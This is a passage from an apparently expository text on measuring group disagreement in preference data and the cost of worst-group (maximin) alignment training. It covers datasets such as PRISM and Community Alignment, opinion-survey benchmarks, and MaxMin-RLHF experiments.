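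*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) did record annotators' demographics and found little difference between groups. Annotators read scenarios and picked the better of two actions, one of which displayed a particular trait. The roughly 23,000 judgments came mainly from the US and the UK. The share of choices that favored the trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. This makes large, consistent differences in taste less likely, but it does not rule out reversals, since two groups could each favor a trait in half the scenarios, but in opposite halves.

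Automated evaluation can hide even the disagreement that annotators recorded. Researchers often compute win rates with a language model as the judge. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which annotators agreed. When annotators disagreed and one response complied while the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A win rate from such a judge reflects one consistent set of preferences, so if a worst-group experiment uses the same judge for every group, the result is a poor measure of how satisfied the groups are.

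### What PRISM recorded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has much wider coverage. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each that roughly matched the British and American populations. In late 2023 they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Before each conversation, the participant chose whether to talk about anything, something that represented their values, or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

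Some models' ranks changed a lot with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These are among the largest shifts, and chance may account for part of them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, support for the top ten models became fairly even. Only about 900 participants came from outside the two national samples, so each world region contributes a few hundred at most.

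Subject matter also changed the ranks. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Topics also varied by region, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. The researchers limited the effect of these differences by analyzing a subset with equal numbers of conversations under each instruction.

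They also found that no model was most people's first choice. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. They take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. That may be right, but the same figure could arise if everyone had the same tastes. If everyone had the same rewards, with the best model 0.9 ahead of three equal rivals, and chose with the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, they would prefer the best model to any one rival 71% of the time and pick it from all four 45% of the time.

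Another of their experiments comes closer to the trade-off in worst-group training. The researchers let small samples of Americans choose a model by average rating, then measured how much other participants liked the choice. The population as a whole rated the models picked by samples of 100 white participants higher than those picked by samples of 100 representative participants, but non-white participants rated them lower. The choice with higher average satisfaction therefore left a smaller group less satisfied, although the experiment only compared existing models and did not train any.

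PRISM's design also keeps out disagreement about length, which was the most frequent cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. Yet when many of the participants returned for the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The original data could hardly show whether a group prefers short answers.

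Each PRISM prompt has only one annotator, so researchers cannot directly count the comparisons on which two groups' majorities differ. They can still compare how groups rate models or kinds of answer.

### Answers that annotators never see

The researchers limited length on purpose, so that omission is easy to see. Models can also narrow the choice without anyone intending it. The clearest evidence comes from a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before they collected the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses in their own language: two that expressed opposite values, one that was balanced, and one default answer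 from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasizes personal autonomy. A choice counted as 1 if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices.

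The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. People's scores spread far more widely around the balanced position, and only 41% fell in the region the models covered.

A person counted as covered if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The remaining 59% were more traditional than the most traditional model, or more concerned with security than the model most concerned with it. They would not necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, and someone can lean traditional on average while being happy with a secular packing list. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly,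 but some leaned toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

For preference data, the more serious problem is that a model offers too narrow a range of answers. Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues report that 60–80% of sets of four such responses contained no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. That implies 20–40% of sets included each type, but the averages in their chart are 15% for traditional answers and 30% for survival-oriented ones. More randomness did not reliably widen the range, since a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

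A short calculation shows why repeated sampling is such a poor remedy. If each response is traditional with probability $t$, independently of the others, a set of four contains at least one traditional response with probability

$$1-(1-t)^4$$

A coverage of 15% corresponds to $t \approx 0.04$. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 responses per prompt, instead of four, to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Annotators can't read that many, and nearly all of the extra responses would repeat views already included.

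### Sampling for contrast

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They found it was enough to instruct a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The instruction named none of the values in the survey, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

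To test whether this matters for training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts. The first contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the second came from repeated sampling of Llama 3.3 70B, and the third came from the same model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator with one consistent preference, such as always picking the more traditional response. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices with several standard methods, including direct preference optimization, and used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the original.

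With PRISM's original responses or repeated samples, the fine-tuned models won about as often as chance. With negatively correlated samples, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. The improvement extended to secular and self-expressive values, even though the usual candidates already contain them, because an annotator who prefers secular answers can't show that preference when all four candidates are secular. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, but these didn't provide the needed contrast because they had the same leanings.

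The simulated annotator makes this a strong test of the candidates, because a judge that applies one criterion should be easier to learn from than real people, who are inconsistent and care about many things at once. If a model cannot learn even that judge's preference from PRISM's responses, a reward model fitted to a real group with traditional values is unlikely to learn that group's preferences from them. The test does not establish how much such a group would gain, because GPT-4o both chose the training responses and decided the win rates.

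The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each opening prompt, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can look for reversals directly. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

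### What similar responses do to the price

PRISM covers many countries and contains many conversations about values, but its participants chose among responses that mostly expressed similar values. Two groups may therefore look alike in PRISM because they agree, or because they never saw the responses on which they disagree. This limits its use for estimating the price of fairness. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another multi-country dataset, also criticizes the similarity of PRISM's responses and adds that PRISM leans heavily toward Western countries.

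The difference can be large. Return to the basic model with an 80% majority, and suppose that the groups would disagree on 30% of prompts if they saw both a secular and a traditional answer. If only 15% of candidate sets include a traditional one, the disagreement shows up on 4.5% of prompts:

| Candidate sets that reveal the disagreement | Contested prompts in the data | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
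| 15% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 18% | 5.6% |
| All | 30% | 9.6% |

The groups are the same in every row. An estimate of 1.4% would be accurate for a model that could give only the kinds of answer in the first row, and a strong KL penalty can keep a trained model nearly that limited. The estimate would then be low because the model had nothing better to offer the minority. It would stop applying once developers loosened the penalty or started from a model with a wider range of answers.

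The same doubt applies to some of the evidence for a large shared component. In PRISM-X, personal tuning won 31.8% of first choices, against 28.5% for pooled tuning. This advantage may be small partly because PRISM's original responses contrasted too little to teach a model much about personal preferences. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Reward Basis Decomposition also found no predictive value in personal deviations on Community Alignment, where the candidate responses do contrast. Many people may not care much about the values expressed in a travel recommendation, even when they can choose between responses that express different ones.

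Using contrasting candidate responses can also exaggerate conflict. A model told to represent diverse values may write a pointedly religious answer to a question about time management. People will disagree about that answer, but no developer would want a model to give it. The relevant responses are those a trained model might produce. That set is wider than PRISM's and perhaps narrower than the one negatively correlated sampling yields.

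A wider set of responses may even reduce the sacrifice that worst-group alignment requires, if it contains a good compromise. In the five-country survey, people's scores centered on the balanced position, which is encouraging, but each score is an average and doesn't show which responses the person chose. Someone who always chose the balanced response scores 0.5, and so does someone who chose the traditional response to half the prompts and the secular response to the rest. A balanced model is ideal for the first person, but the second might find its response wrong every time.

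## Disagreement measured on political and moral questions

On everyday requests, groups mostly wanted similar answers or never saw the answers that would have divided them. Moral and political questions seem more likely to set groups directly against each other, which raises the cost of worst-group training, and some do. But many contested questions divide people within each group, and many differences between groups are only of degree.

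### Four kinds of choice

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared people's choices in four datasets:

| Dataset | What people chose between | What describes the options |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 5 features, such as years of life gained and years of waiting |
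| 412 Food Rescue | Two possible recipients of donated food | 7 features, such as poverty, distance and time since the last donation |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem, where only one group can survive | 20 character types, such as doctors, criminals and dogs |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot responses | 15 qualities computed from the text |

The kidney respondents each made about 400 choices. The food data come from 19 people with a stake in the 412 Food Rescue program, who each made 45 choices. The researchers kept people with 100 to 500 responses from Moral Machine, a public website, and 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses from Community Alignment.

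Each person has a weight for every feature, fitted using the Bradley-Terry formula. The sign of a weight shows whether the person likes or dislikes the feature, and its size shows how much the feature matters. In the kidney and food data, most people's weights for a feature had the same sign but different sizes. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, many people had a positive weight for a feature and many others had a negative one.

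Participants in Moral Machine also broadly agreed on some choices. According to Motherboard's *Moral Machine*, more than two million people from 233 countries and territories took part, and overall they preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, and more people over fewer.

People who like the same features can still disagree about particular choices. Suppose two people want donated food to go to recipients who are poor and close by. One gives poverty a weight of 2 and closeness a weight of 1, and the other does the reverse. If recipient A is one unit poorer than recipient B but one unit farther away, the first person prefers A and the second prefers B. A chatbot can often avoid this kind of conflict by writing one response with both qualities, like the short positive movie review, but a kidney can go to only one patient.

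The researchers measured agreement about choices with what they call the average majority margin. For each comparison, they took the share of people whose fitted weights favor the more popular option and subtracted the share who favor the other. The result is twice the margin defined earlier and covers everyone in a dataset instead of one group.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Average size of the majority | Choices predicted correctly | Loss under random dictatorship |
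|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | 0.66 | 83% | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 80% | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 0.52 | 76% | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 71% | 60.1% | 41.8% |

Food Rescue has a lower margin than Community Alignment even though its participants mostly like the same features. The number is rough because it is based on 19 people, but it fits the point of the poverty and distance example, that the margin depends on how the available options trade one feature against another.

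The Moral Machine figure may exaggerate disagreement. The fitted weights predicted only 60.1% of choices the researchers had held back. Their log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Errors in the weights lower the majority margin. If everyone agreed on every comparison but the fitted weights got each person's preference backwards 30% of the time, the margin would be 0.40, almost exactly the reported value. Moral Machine participants surely disagree about some things, but we can't tell how much from these data. The kidney data are far more reliable, since respondents changed their answer on only 6.9% of repeated questions.

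### Welfare compared with a coin flip

The last column of the table depends on how the researchers measure welfare. Let $u_n(y)$ be the utility of option $y$ to person $n$, and $P(y)$ the probability that the model picks $y$ over the alternative $y'$. The person's welfare is

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(u_n(y)-u_n(y')\big)\big(P(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

averaged over the comparisons the model will face. If someone gets 2 more units of utility from $y$ than from $y'$, a model that picks $y$ 90% of the time gives that person a welfare of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A model that picks $y$ 10% of the time gives −0.8, and a coin flip gives zero. This matches the normalization that counted the midpoint between two responses as zero. The unit is less secure, because people who choose more consistently get larger fitted weights and so count for more in the average.

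A random dictatorship draws one person at random for each comparison and follows that person's preference. The researchers study it because nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Its loss is the share of the highest attainable average welfare that it fails to achieve.

The link to the majority margin is easy to see when everyone has equal stakes in every comparison and the margin is always $M$. Always choosing the popular option gives an average welfare proportional to $M \times \tfrac12$. The random dictatorship chooses it with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{M}{2}$, so average welfare is proportional to $M \times \tfrac{M}{2}$, and

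$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{M^2/2}{M/2} = 1-M$$

This predicts losses of 34%, 40%, 48% and 59% for the four datasets, but the actual losses are 14 to 18 percentage points lower. One reason is that margins vary. Lopsided comparisons contribute most to average welfare, and the random dictatorship loses little on them.

In theory the loss can approach 100% when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that this pattern did not generally arise in their data.

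These losses also matter for ordinary pooled RLHF. The paper proves that if a model faces the same kinds of comparison in use as in training, each person's expected welfare under pooled RLHF is the same as if the model copied a randomly drawn annotator on each comparison. This is a random dictatorship when annotators choose consistently and all label equal shares of the data. Pooled training on Community Alignment would then fall about a quarter short of the best average, making it a weak baseline for judging a worst-group model.

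### From random dictatorship to maximin

None of the losses in the table is a price of fairness. Take an 80% majority that disagrees with the minority on every question, so that the majority margin is 0.60, as in Community Alignment. In one version both groups have equal stakes in every question. In the other, the majority cares four times as much about religion as about money, and the minority the reverse:

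| Stakes | Loss under random dictatorship | Loss under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on every question | 40% | 100% |
| Each group cares more about a different topic | 40% | 0% |

The second row is the earlier example in which the groups trade religious questions for financial ones. Random dictatorship doesn't produce this trade because it takes no account of how strongly people feel. The 100% loss in the first row is the same outcome as the 37.5% loss in the basic two-group model, but measured against a coin flip, so that an average satisfaction of 0.50 counts as zero. Percentages from this paper are therefore not comparable with losses calculated on a scale from 0 to 1.

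The researchers' experiments with welfare floors are closer to maximin. On Community Alignment, average training, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship all left some annotators with negative welfare, meaning they were worse off than under a coin flip. The gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widened as the researchers assumed more consistent choices. The paper charts both extremes for all four datasets but does not state the values. Requiring everyone's welfare to stay above a floor lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this drop was due to a small number of people who would otherwise have been below the floor.

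The maximin floor is the highest floor that any model can meet. It is at least zero, because a coin flip on every comparison gives everyone exactly zero. Meeting it therefore reduces average welfare by at least as much as meeting a floor of zero does. The paper shows how to compute the maximin floor but does not report how much average welfare is lost by meeting it.

That cost would in any case be a poor estimate for worst-group training, because the experiments protect 2,387 individuals instead of a few groups. If people's preferences point in enough different directions, every model except a coin flip leaves someone below zero, so protecting everyone eliminates the entire gain. Averaging preferences within groups removes many of these extremes. The same method works for groups, and applying it to the countries in Community Alignment would give a much closer estimate of the price of fairness.

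### What opinion surveys measure

Questions about kidneys and trolleys are moral but not especially political. For political disagreement, the main sources are opinion polls that researchers have turned into tests for language models.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. For each country, the dataset gives the share of respondents who chose each answer. Other researchers have since trained models on these shares.

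To compare a model's answers with a country's, the paper uses one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The same distance can compare two countries. If $P$ and $Q$ are their answer shares and $M$ is the average of the two, it is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert M)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 when no answer occurs in both countries.

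One question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The economy was the choice of 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians. If everyone else chose democracy, American and Russian majorities want opposite things, and the distance between the countries is 0.37. As with total variation, though, groups that agree can be just as far apart:

| Share choosing the first answer | Opposed majorities? | Distance |
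|---|---|---|
| 41% of Americans, 83% of Russians | Yes | 0.37 |
| 60% and 95% (hypothetical) | No | 0.37 |
| 45% and 55% (hypothetical) | Yes | 0.09 |

Another question shows the opposite pattern. It divides people sharply, but it does not divide Americans from Russians. When Pew asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of people in each country called it unacceptable. Among Russians, about 42% called it acceptable, and the rest gave other answers.

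Here too, a simulated group looks more united than the real one. When Durmus and colleagues asked a language model to answer as a Russian would, it assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable".

OpinionQA, the dataset from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), covers differences within the United States. It has 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls, on topics from abortion to automation. Thousands of people answered each poll, and the dataset gives the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as party, age and religion.

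Many of these questions have ordered answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Measures like total variation ignore the order, so moving from the first answer to the second counts as much as moving to the last. The researchers therefore number the answers and use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement that turns one group's answers into the other's. For a question with $N$ answers, agreement between two groups is

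$$1 - \frac{W(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the groups' answer shares. Averaging over questions gives an overall score. The calculation leaves out refusals and places a final "neither" option at the middle of the scale.

This measure doesn't identify reversals either. Suppose the possible answers are "strongly favor", "favor", "oppose" and "strongly oppose". A group that unanimously answers "favor" has an agreement of 0.67 with a unanimous "strongly favor" group and also with a unanimous "oppose" group, because both answers are one step away. But only the "favor" and "oppose" groups want opposite policies.

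In the best-known result from OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, language models agree with the American public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. This result also doesn't show on how many questions the two parties' majorities disagree. They also suggest that aligning a model with both parties on abortion, for example, may be impossible. No set of answers can match two different distributions, but both parties might still accept the same response.

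### Do political topics divide groups?

A simple calculation shows why many differences in opinion are only differences of degree. Suppose average support for the statements in a survey ranges evenly from 20% to 80%, and two equally large groups always differ by 10 percentage points. Their majorities disagree only when average support is between 45% and 55%, which is true of one statement in six. With a difference of 20 points, the majorities disagree on a third of the statements, and with 40 points, on two thirds. GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA contain the answer shares needed to count the statements on which majorities disagree, and that count would be much more useful here than an average distance.

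Even a clear reversal may cost little. Consider a chatbot that must take a side on the democracy question, and suppose each user gets a satisfaction of 1 if it takes theirs and 0 otherwise. If it always sides with the economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians are satisfied. Maximin makes it choose each side half the time, which gives both countries 0.50. The price depends on who uses the chatbot:

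| Users | Best side on average | Highest average satisfaction | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% American, 20% Russian | Democracy | 0.504 | 0.8% |
| Half and half | Economy | 0.621 | 19.5% |
| 80% Russian, 20% American | Economy | 0.747 | 33.1% |

The loss in the first row is so small because Americans are nearly evenly split. About half of them are dissatisfied whatever the chatbot does, so giving up the majority's answer loses almost nothing. In the last row, maximin gives up a strong Russian consensus to satisfy a slim American majority. The basic two-group model treated each group as united, so the loss depended only on group size and how often the groups conflicted. For real countries, it also depends on how united each one is.

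Studies of offensive language give some indirect evidence about the usual demographic groups. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared the results with labels from people of known gender, education and, in most cases, race. The models' probability of agreeing with an annotator ranged only from 46% to 55% across demographic groups, and the differences had no consistent direction. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the two toxicity datasets.

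Disagreement among the annotators predicted how often the models agreed with them much better than any of these traits did. This suggests that the disputed texts mostly divided people within groups. But two groups that agree with a model equally often could still disagree with each other, because each may agree with it on different texts. Brown and colleagues also did not examine political party, the trait most likely to matter on political questions.

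### How much countries' values differ

*PLURAL* (July 2026) provides evidence for lasting differences between countries. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, using 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave and a sample of 100 people from each of 20 countries. Language models used each person's answers to write invented requests for advice, each paired with one response that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

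To check for national differences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a person came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. Its accuracy was 89.4% with survey answers and 78.0% with the invented comparisons, against 20% for random guessing.

Countries can be this easy to tell apart even when their majorities agree on every question. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with each of 100 unrelated statements. Counting how many statements a person accepts identifies the right country about 85% of the time, because the small differences add up. The classifier's accuracy therefore shows that nationality matters to people's values, but not how often national majorities conflict.

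The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the five countries. These models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles, or 30% with another training method. So a shared model may give up less than surveys suggest, at least compared with the separate models that current training can produce. People in each country might still want a model that fully reflected their values, and a shared model would fall short of that.

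About 70% or more of judgments in India and Japan favored the country's own model over the untrained one, while the result in Brazil was close enough to an even split that it could be chance. However, the evaluators judged which response was more typical of their country's values, not which they would rather receive, and someone can recognize a response as typically Japanese without wanting it.

### Opinions and preferences about answers

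Opinion surveys also don't measure the preferences that matter in training, which are preferences between responses. Someone who thinks employers should favor citizens may want a chatbot to agree, set out the arguments, or just explain the relevant employment law. *PLURAL* invents comparisons on the assumption that people prefer responses that match their survey answers, but no survey respondent judged those responses.

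*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* narrows the gap by turning items from personality questionnaires into scenarios. A statement about trying to see things from the other person's side, for example, becomes a quarrel in which a user must decide what to do. The annotators' choices therefore concern advice rather than abstract principles, though the topics are empathy, assertiveness and similar traits, not politics.

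The study also tested what 25 models recommend when people disagree, with each model told to commit to one course of action. Even where annotators split evenly, a model's repeated answers recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Maximin often requires choosing between two answers with equal probability, which these models were far from doing. A model with millions of users would usually give them the same side of a disputed question.

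The study instructed models to commit to an answer, so it could not test the balanced advice that models often give without that instruction. For example, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned a probability of 67.3% to "depends on the situation" on the question about sex between unmarried adults.

Whether a balanced answer helps depends on how much each side likes it. On the democracy question, it would remove the loss from worst-group training if it gave everyone a satisfaction of about 0.50 in the mostly American population, 0.62 in the evenly mixed one and 0.75 in the mostly Russian one. Opinion polls cannot show whether it would reach those levels, because respondents say which side they are on, not how they would feel about an answer that takes neither. Zhang and colleagues offered people in five countries a balanced response alongside two opposed ones, but their prompts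 were everyday requests, where people accept neutrality more easily.

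## Training groups whose wishes can be met together

Surveys and preference datasets can suggest how much worst-group training might lower average satisfaction, but measuring the loss requires training models with both worst-group and ordinary methods and comparing them. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the first such tests. Their two groups had different wishes, some of which seemed contradictory, yet a single model satisfied both groups better than the model it started from. It also had a higher average than the ordinarily trained model, so ordinary training had not found the best average.

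### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method starts from comparisons that record which annotator made each choice but not which group the annotator belongs to. The developer decides how many groups to look for and gives each one a reward model. Two steps then alternate, a procedure known as expectation-maximization:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each of them.
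2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

Once the assignments settle, the language model's own training begins:

3. Compute the language model's expected reward under each group's reward model.
4. Find the group with the lowest expected reward.
5. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps.
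6. Return to step 3.

The first step can separate people with fairly similar tastes if they have made enough choices. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's 20 choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5. The product of the probabilities is then about 38 times higher under the first model. With only three choices it is 1.7 times higher, so mistakes are likely. As with k-means, the procedure returns as many groups as the developer asks for, whether or not those groups exist.

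In the second half, the algorithm switches to the other group as soon as the first group's reward exceeds the other's. Over many rounds, the model should settle near the point where the two rewards are equal, unless one group's reward stays lower throughout.

### What the theorem bounds

The paper motivates the method with its impossibility result about training on a single pooled reward model. For a group $g$ with a share $w_g$ of the annotators, the theorem states that

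$$\text{gap}_g(\pi_{\text{pooled}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w_g)}{M^2}$$

The left side is the alignment gap, the satisfaction a group gives up by using the pooled model instead of one trained for it alone. On the right, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With only two groups, it is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. The other symbols describe the training: $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $M$ limits the size of the numbers that represent a response, $\lambda$ is larger when the responses vary in more ways, and $L$ is larger when the model gives some responses a very low probability. The gap has a lower bound, which is higher for smaller and more distinctive groups.

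The published floor is too high because the proof squares the distance between two reward models but not $\varepsilon(1-w_g)$, the bound on that distance. For a group with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and a fifth of the annotators, this term is 0.32 and its square is 0.10, so the corrected floor is about a third of the published one. The corrected floor still rises in the same circumstances.

An exact expression for the gap follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty:

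$$\text{gap}_g(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_g^*\big)$$

The gap is zero only when the shared model is identical to the group's ideal model $\pi_g^*$. If two groups have different ideal models, every shared model, including the one that worst-group training produces, leaves at least one of them with a gap. The theorem therefore bounds the gap that results from sharing a model rather than the price of fairness.

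### Short, positive movie reviews

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80%, preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and the remaining 20% always chose the shorter text. Pooled training produced very positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

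By the compromise-response formula, a response that fully satisfies both groups removes the loss. But then average training should also find it, since the majority has nothing against short reviews. The KL penalty helps to explain why a model might neglect brevity anyway. Take the stylized rewards from the earlier movie-review table, where each group gets 2 from the feature it wants and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model writes all four kinds of review equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.5:

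| | Positive reviews | Short reviews | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 96% | 69% | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.81 |
| Worst-group training | 88% | 88% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Only a fifth of users care about brevity, so under average training it earns too little reward to move the model far from the reference model. Worst-group training makes the two features equally valuable. This causes a loss of about 3%, which disappears as the penalty weakens. The penalty reduced the loss from worst-group training in the earlier examples of direct conflict, but here it creates a small loss even though the groups don't conflict.

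### Opposite instructions and shared gains

The second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, a larger model that already followed instructions. The simulated annotators came from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, who had GPT-4 choose between responses according to one of six instructions. These form three pairs:

| Test | Group A wants | Group B wants |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An answer that an elementary school student can easily understand | An answer that only a PhD student in the field could understand |
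| P2 | A concise answer | A very informative answer with all the background |
| P3 | A friendly, witty answer, as from a close friend | An unfriendly answer |

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round, the clustering procedure had sorted all of them correctly. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained models on a single pooled reward model, with group A either equal in size to group B or 2, 6 or 10 times as large. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's instruction in turn. These are the resulting win rates, in percent:

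| Training | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With a 10:1 mix, pooled training leaves the smaller group worse off than it was with the original model. MaxMin-RLHF improves on the original model for all six groups.

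That is surprising if one takes the instructions literally. If the two groups in a test wanted exactly opposite things and judged the same answers, every win with one group would be a loss with the other, and the two win rates would add up to 100%. The win rates add up to 100%, 100% and 101% for the 10:1 models, but to 118%, 111% and 113% for MaxMin-RLHF. Setting ties aside, GPT-4 must have preferred MaxMin-RLHF's new answer under both instructions on at least a tenth of the prompts in each test.

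The likely explanation is that opposing groups value some of the same qualities. A correct and well-organized answer can beat a sloppy one whether the judge is looking for warmth or coldness, especially when neither answer is notably warm or cold. In an experiment that supports this, Jang and colleagues trained an earlier Tulu model on GPT-4's judgments of which response was better in general, with no mention of expertise, length or tone. They tested it on all eight combinations of the six preferences. Each combination has an exact opposite in the set, so a change that only moved the model toward some preferences and away from their opposites would win half the time overall. The trained model won 55% of decided comparisons against the original when GPT-4 judged, and 53% when humans did. These gains are similar in size to many of those in the table.

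But training on particular tastes does not always improve general quality. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answers were more helpful overall, their models trained on the six preferences did about as well as the original model. Chakraborty and colleagues did not run that check, so we can only guess at the quality that both of their groups rewarded.

The accuracy of the pooled reward models is another hint about how often the groups disagree. On an even mix of the P1 groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of group A's choices and 70% of group B's. When the groups choose opposite responses, the model can be right about only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, the reversal rate was therefore at most 63%, even though their instructions are opposites. The true rate could be higher if the pairs differed, which is possible because Jang and colleagues had a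 language model write candidate responses to suit each instruction.

Some simulated conflicts leave much less room for a shared answer. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* divided 60 simulated raters into three equal groups. One wanted answers of 20 to 35 words, another 60 to 90 words, and the third 40 to 60 words in a formal, technical style. However good an answer is, its length cannot suit all three groups, because the ranges meet only at 60 words, where just two of them overlap. The concise and informative groups in P2 had no such limits, so a short, informative answer could appeal to both.

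### Fifty prompts and one judge

The differences in the Tulu2 results are small given how few prompts were tested. With 50 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a measured 57.8% is compatible with no improvement. Judging the same prompts several times would reduce the randomness in GPT-4's verdicts but not the randomness from the choice of prompts.

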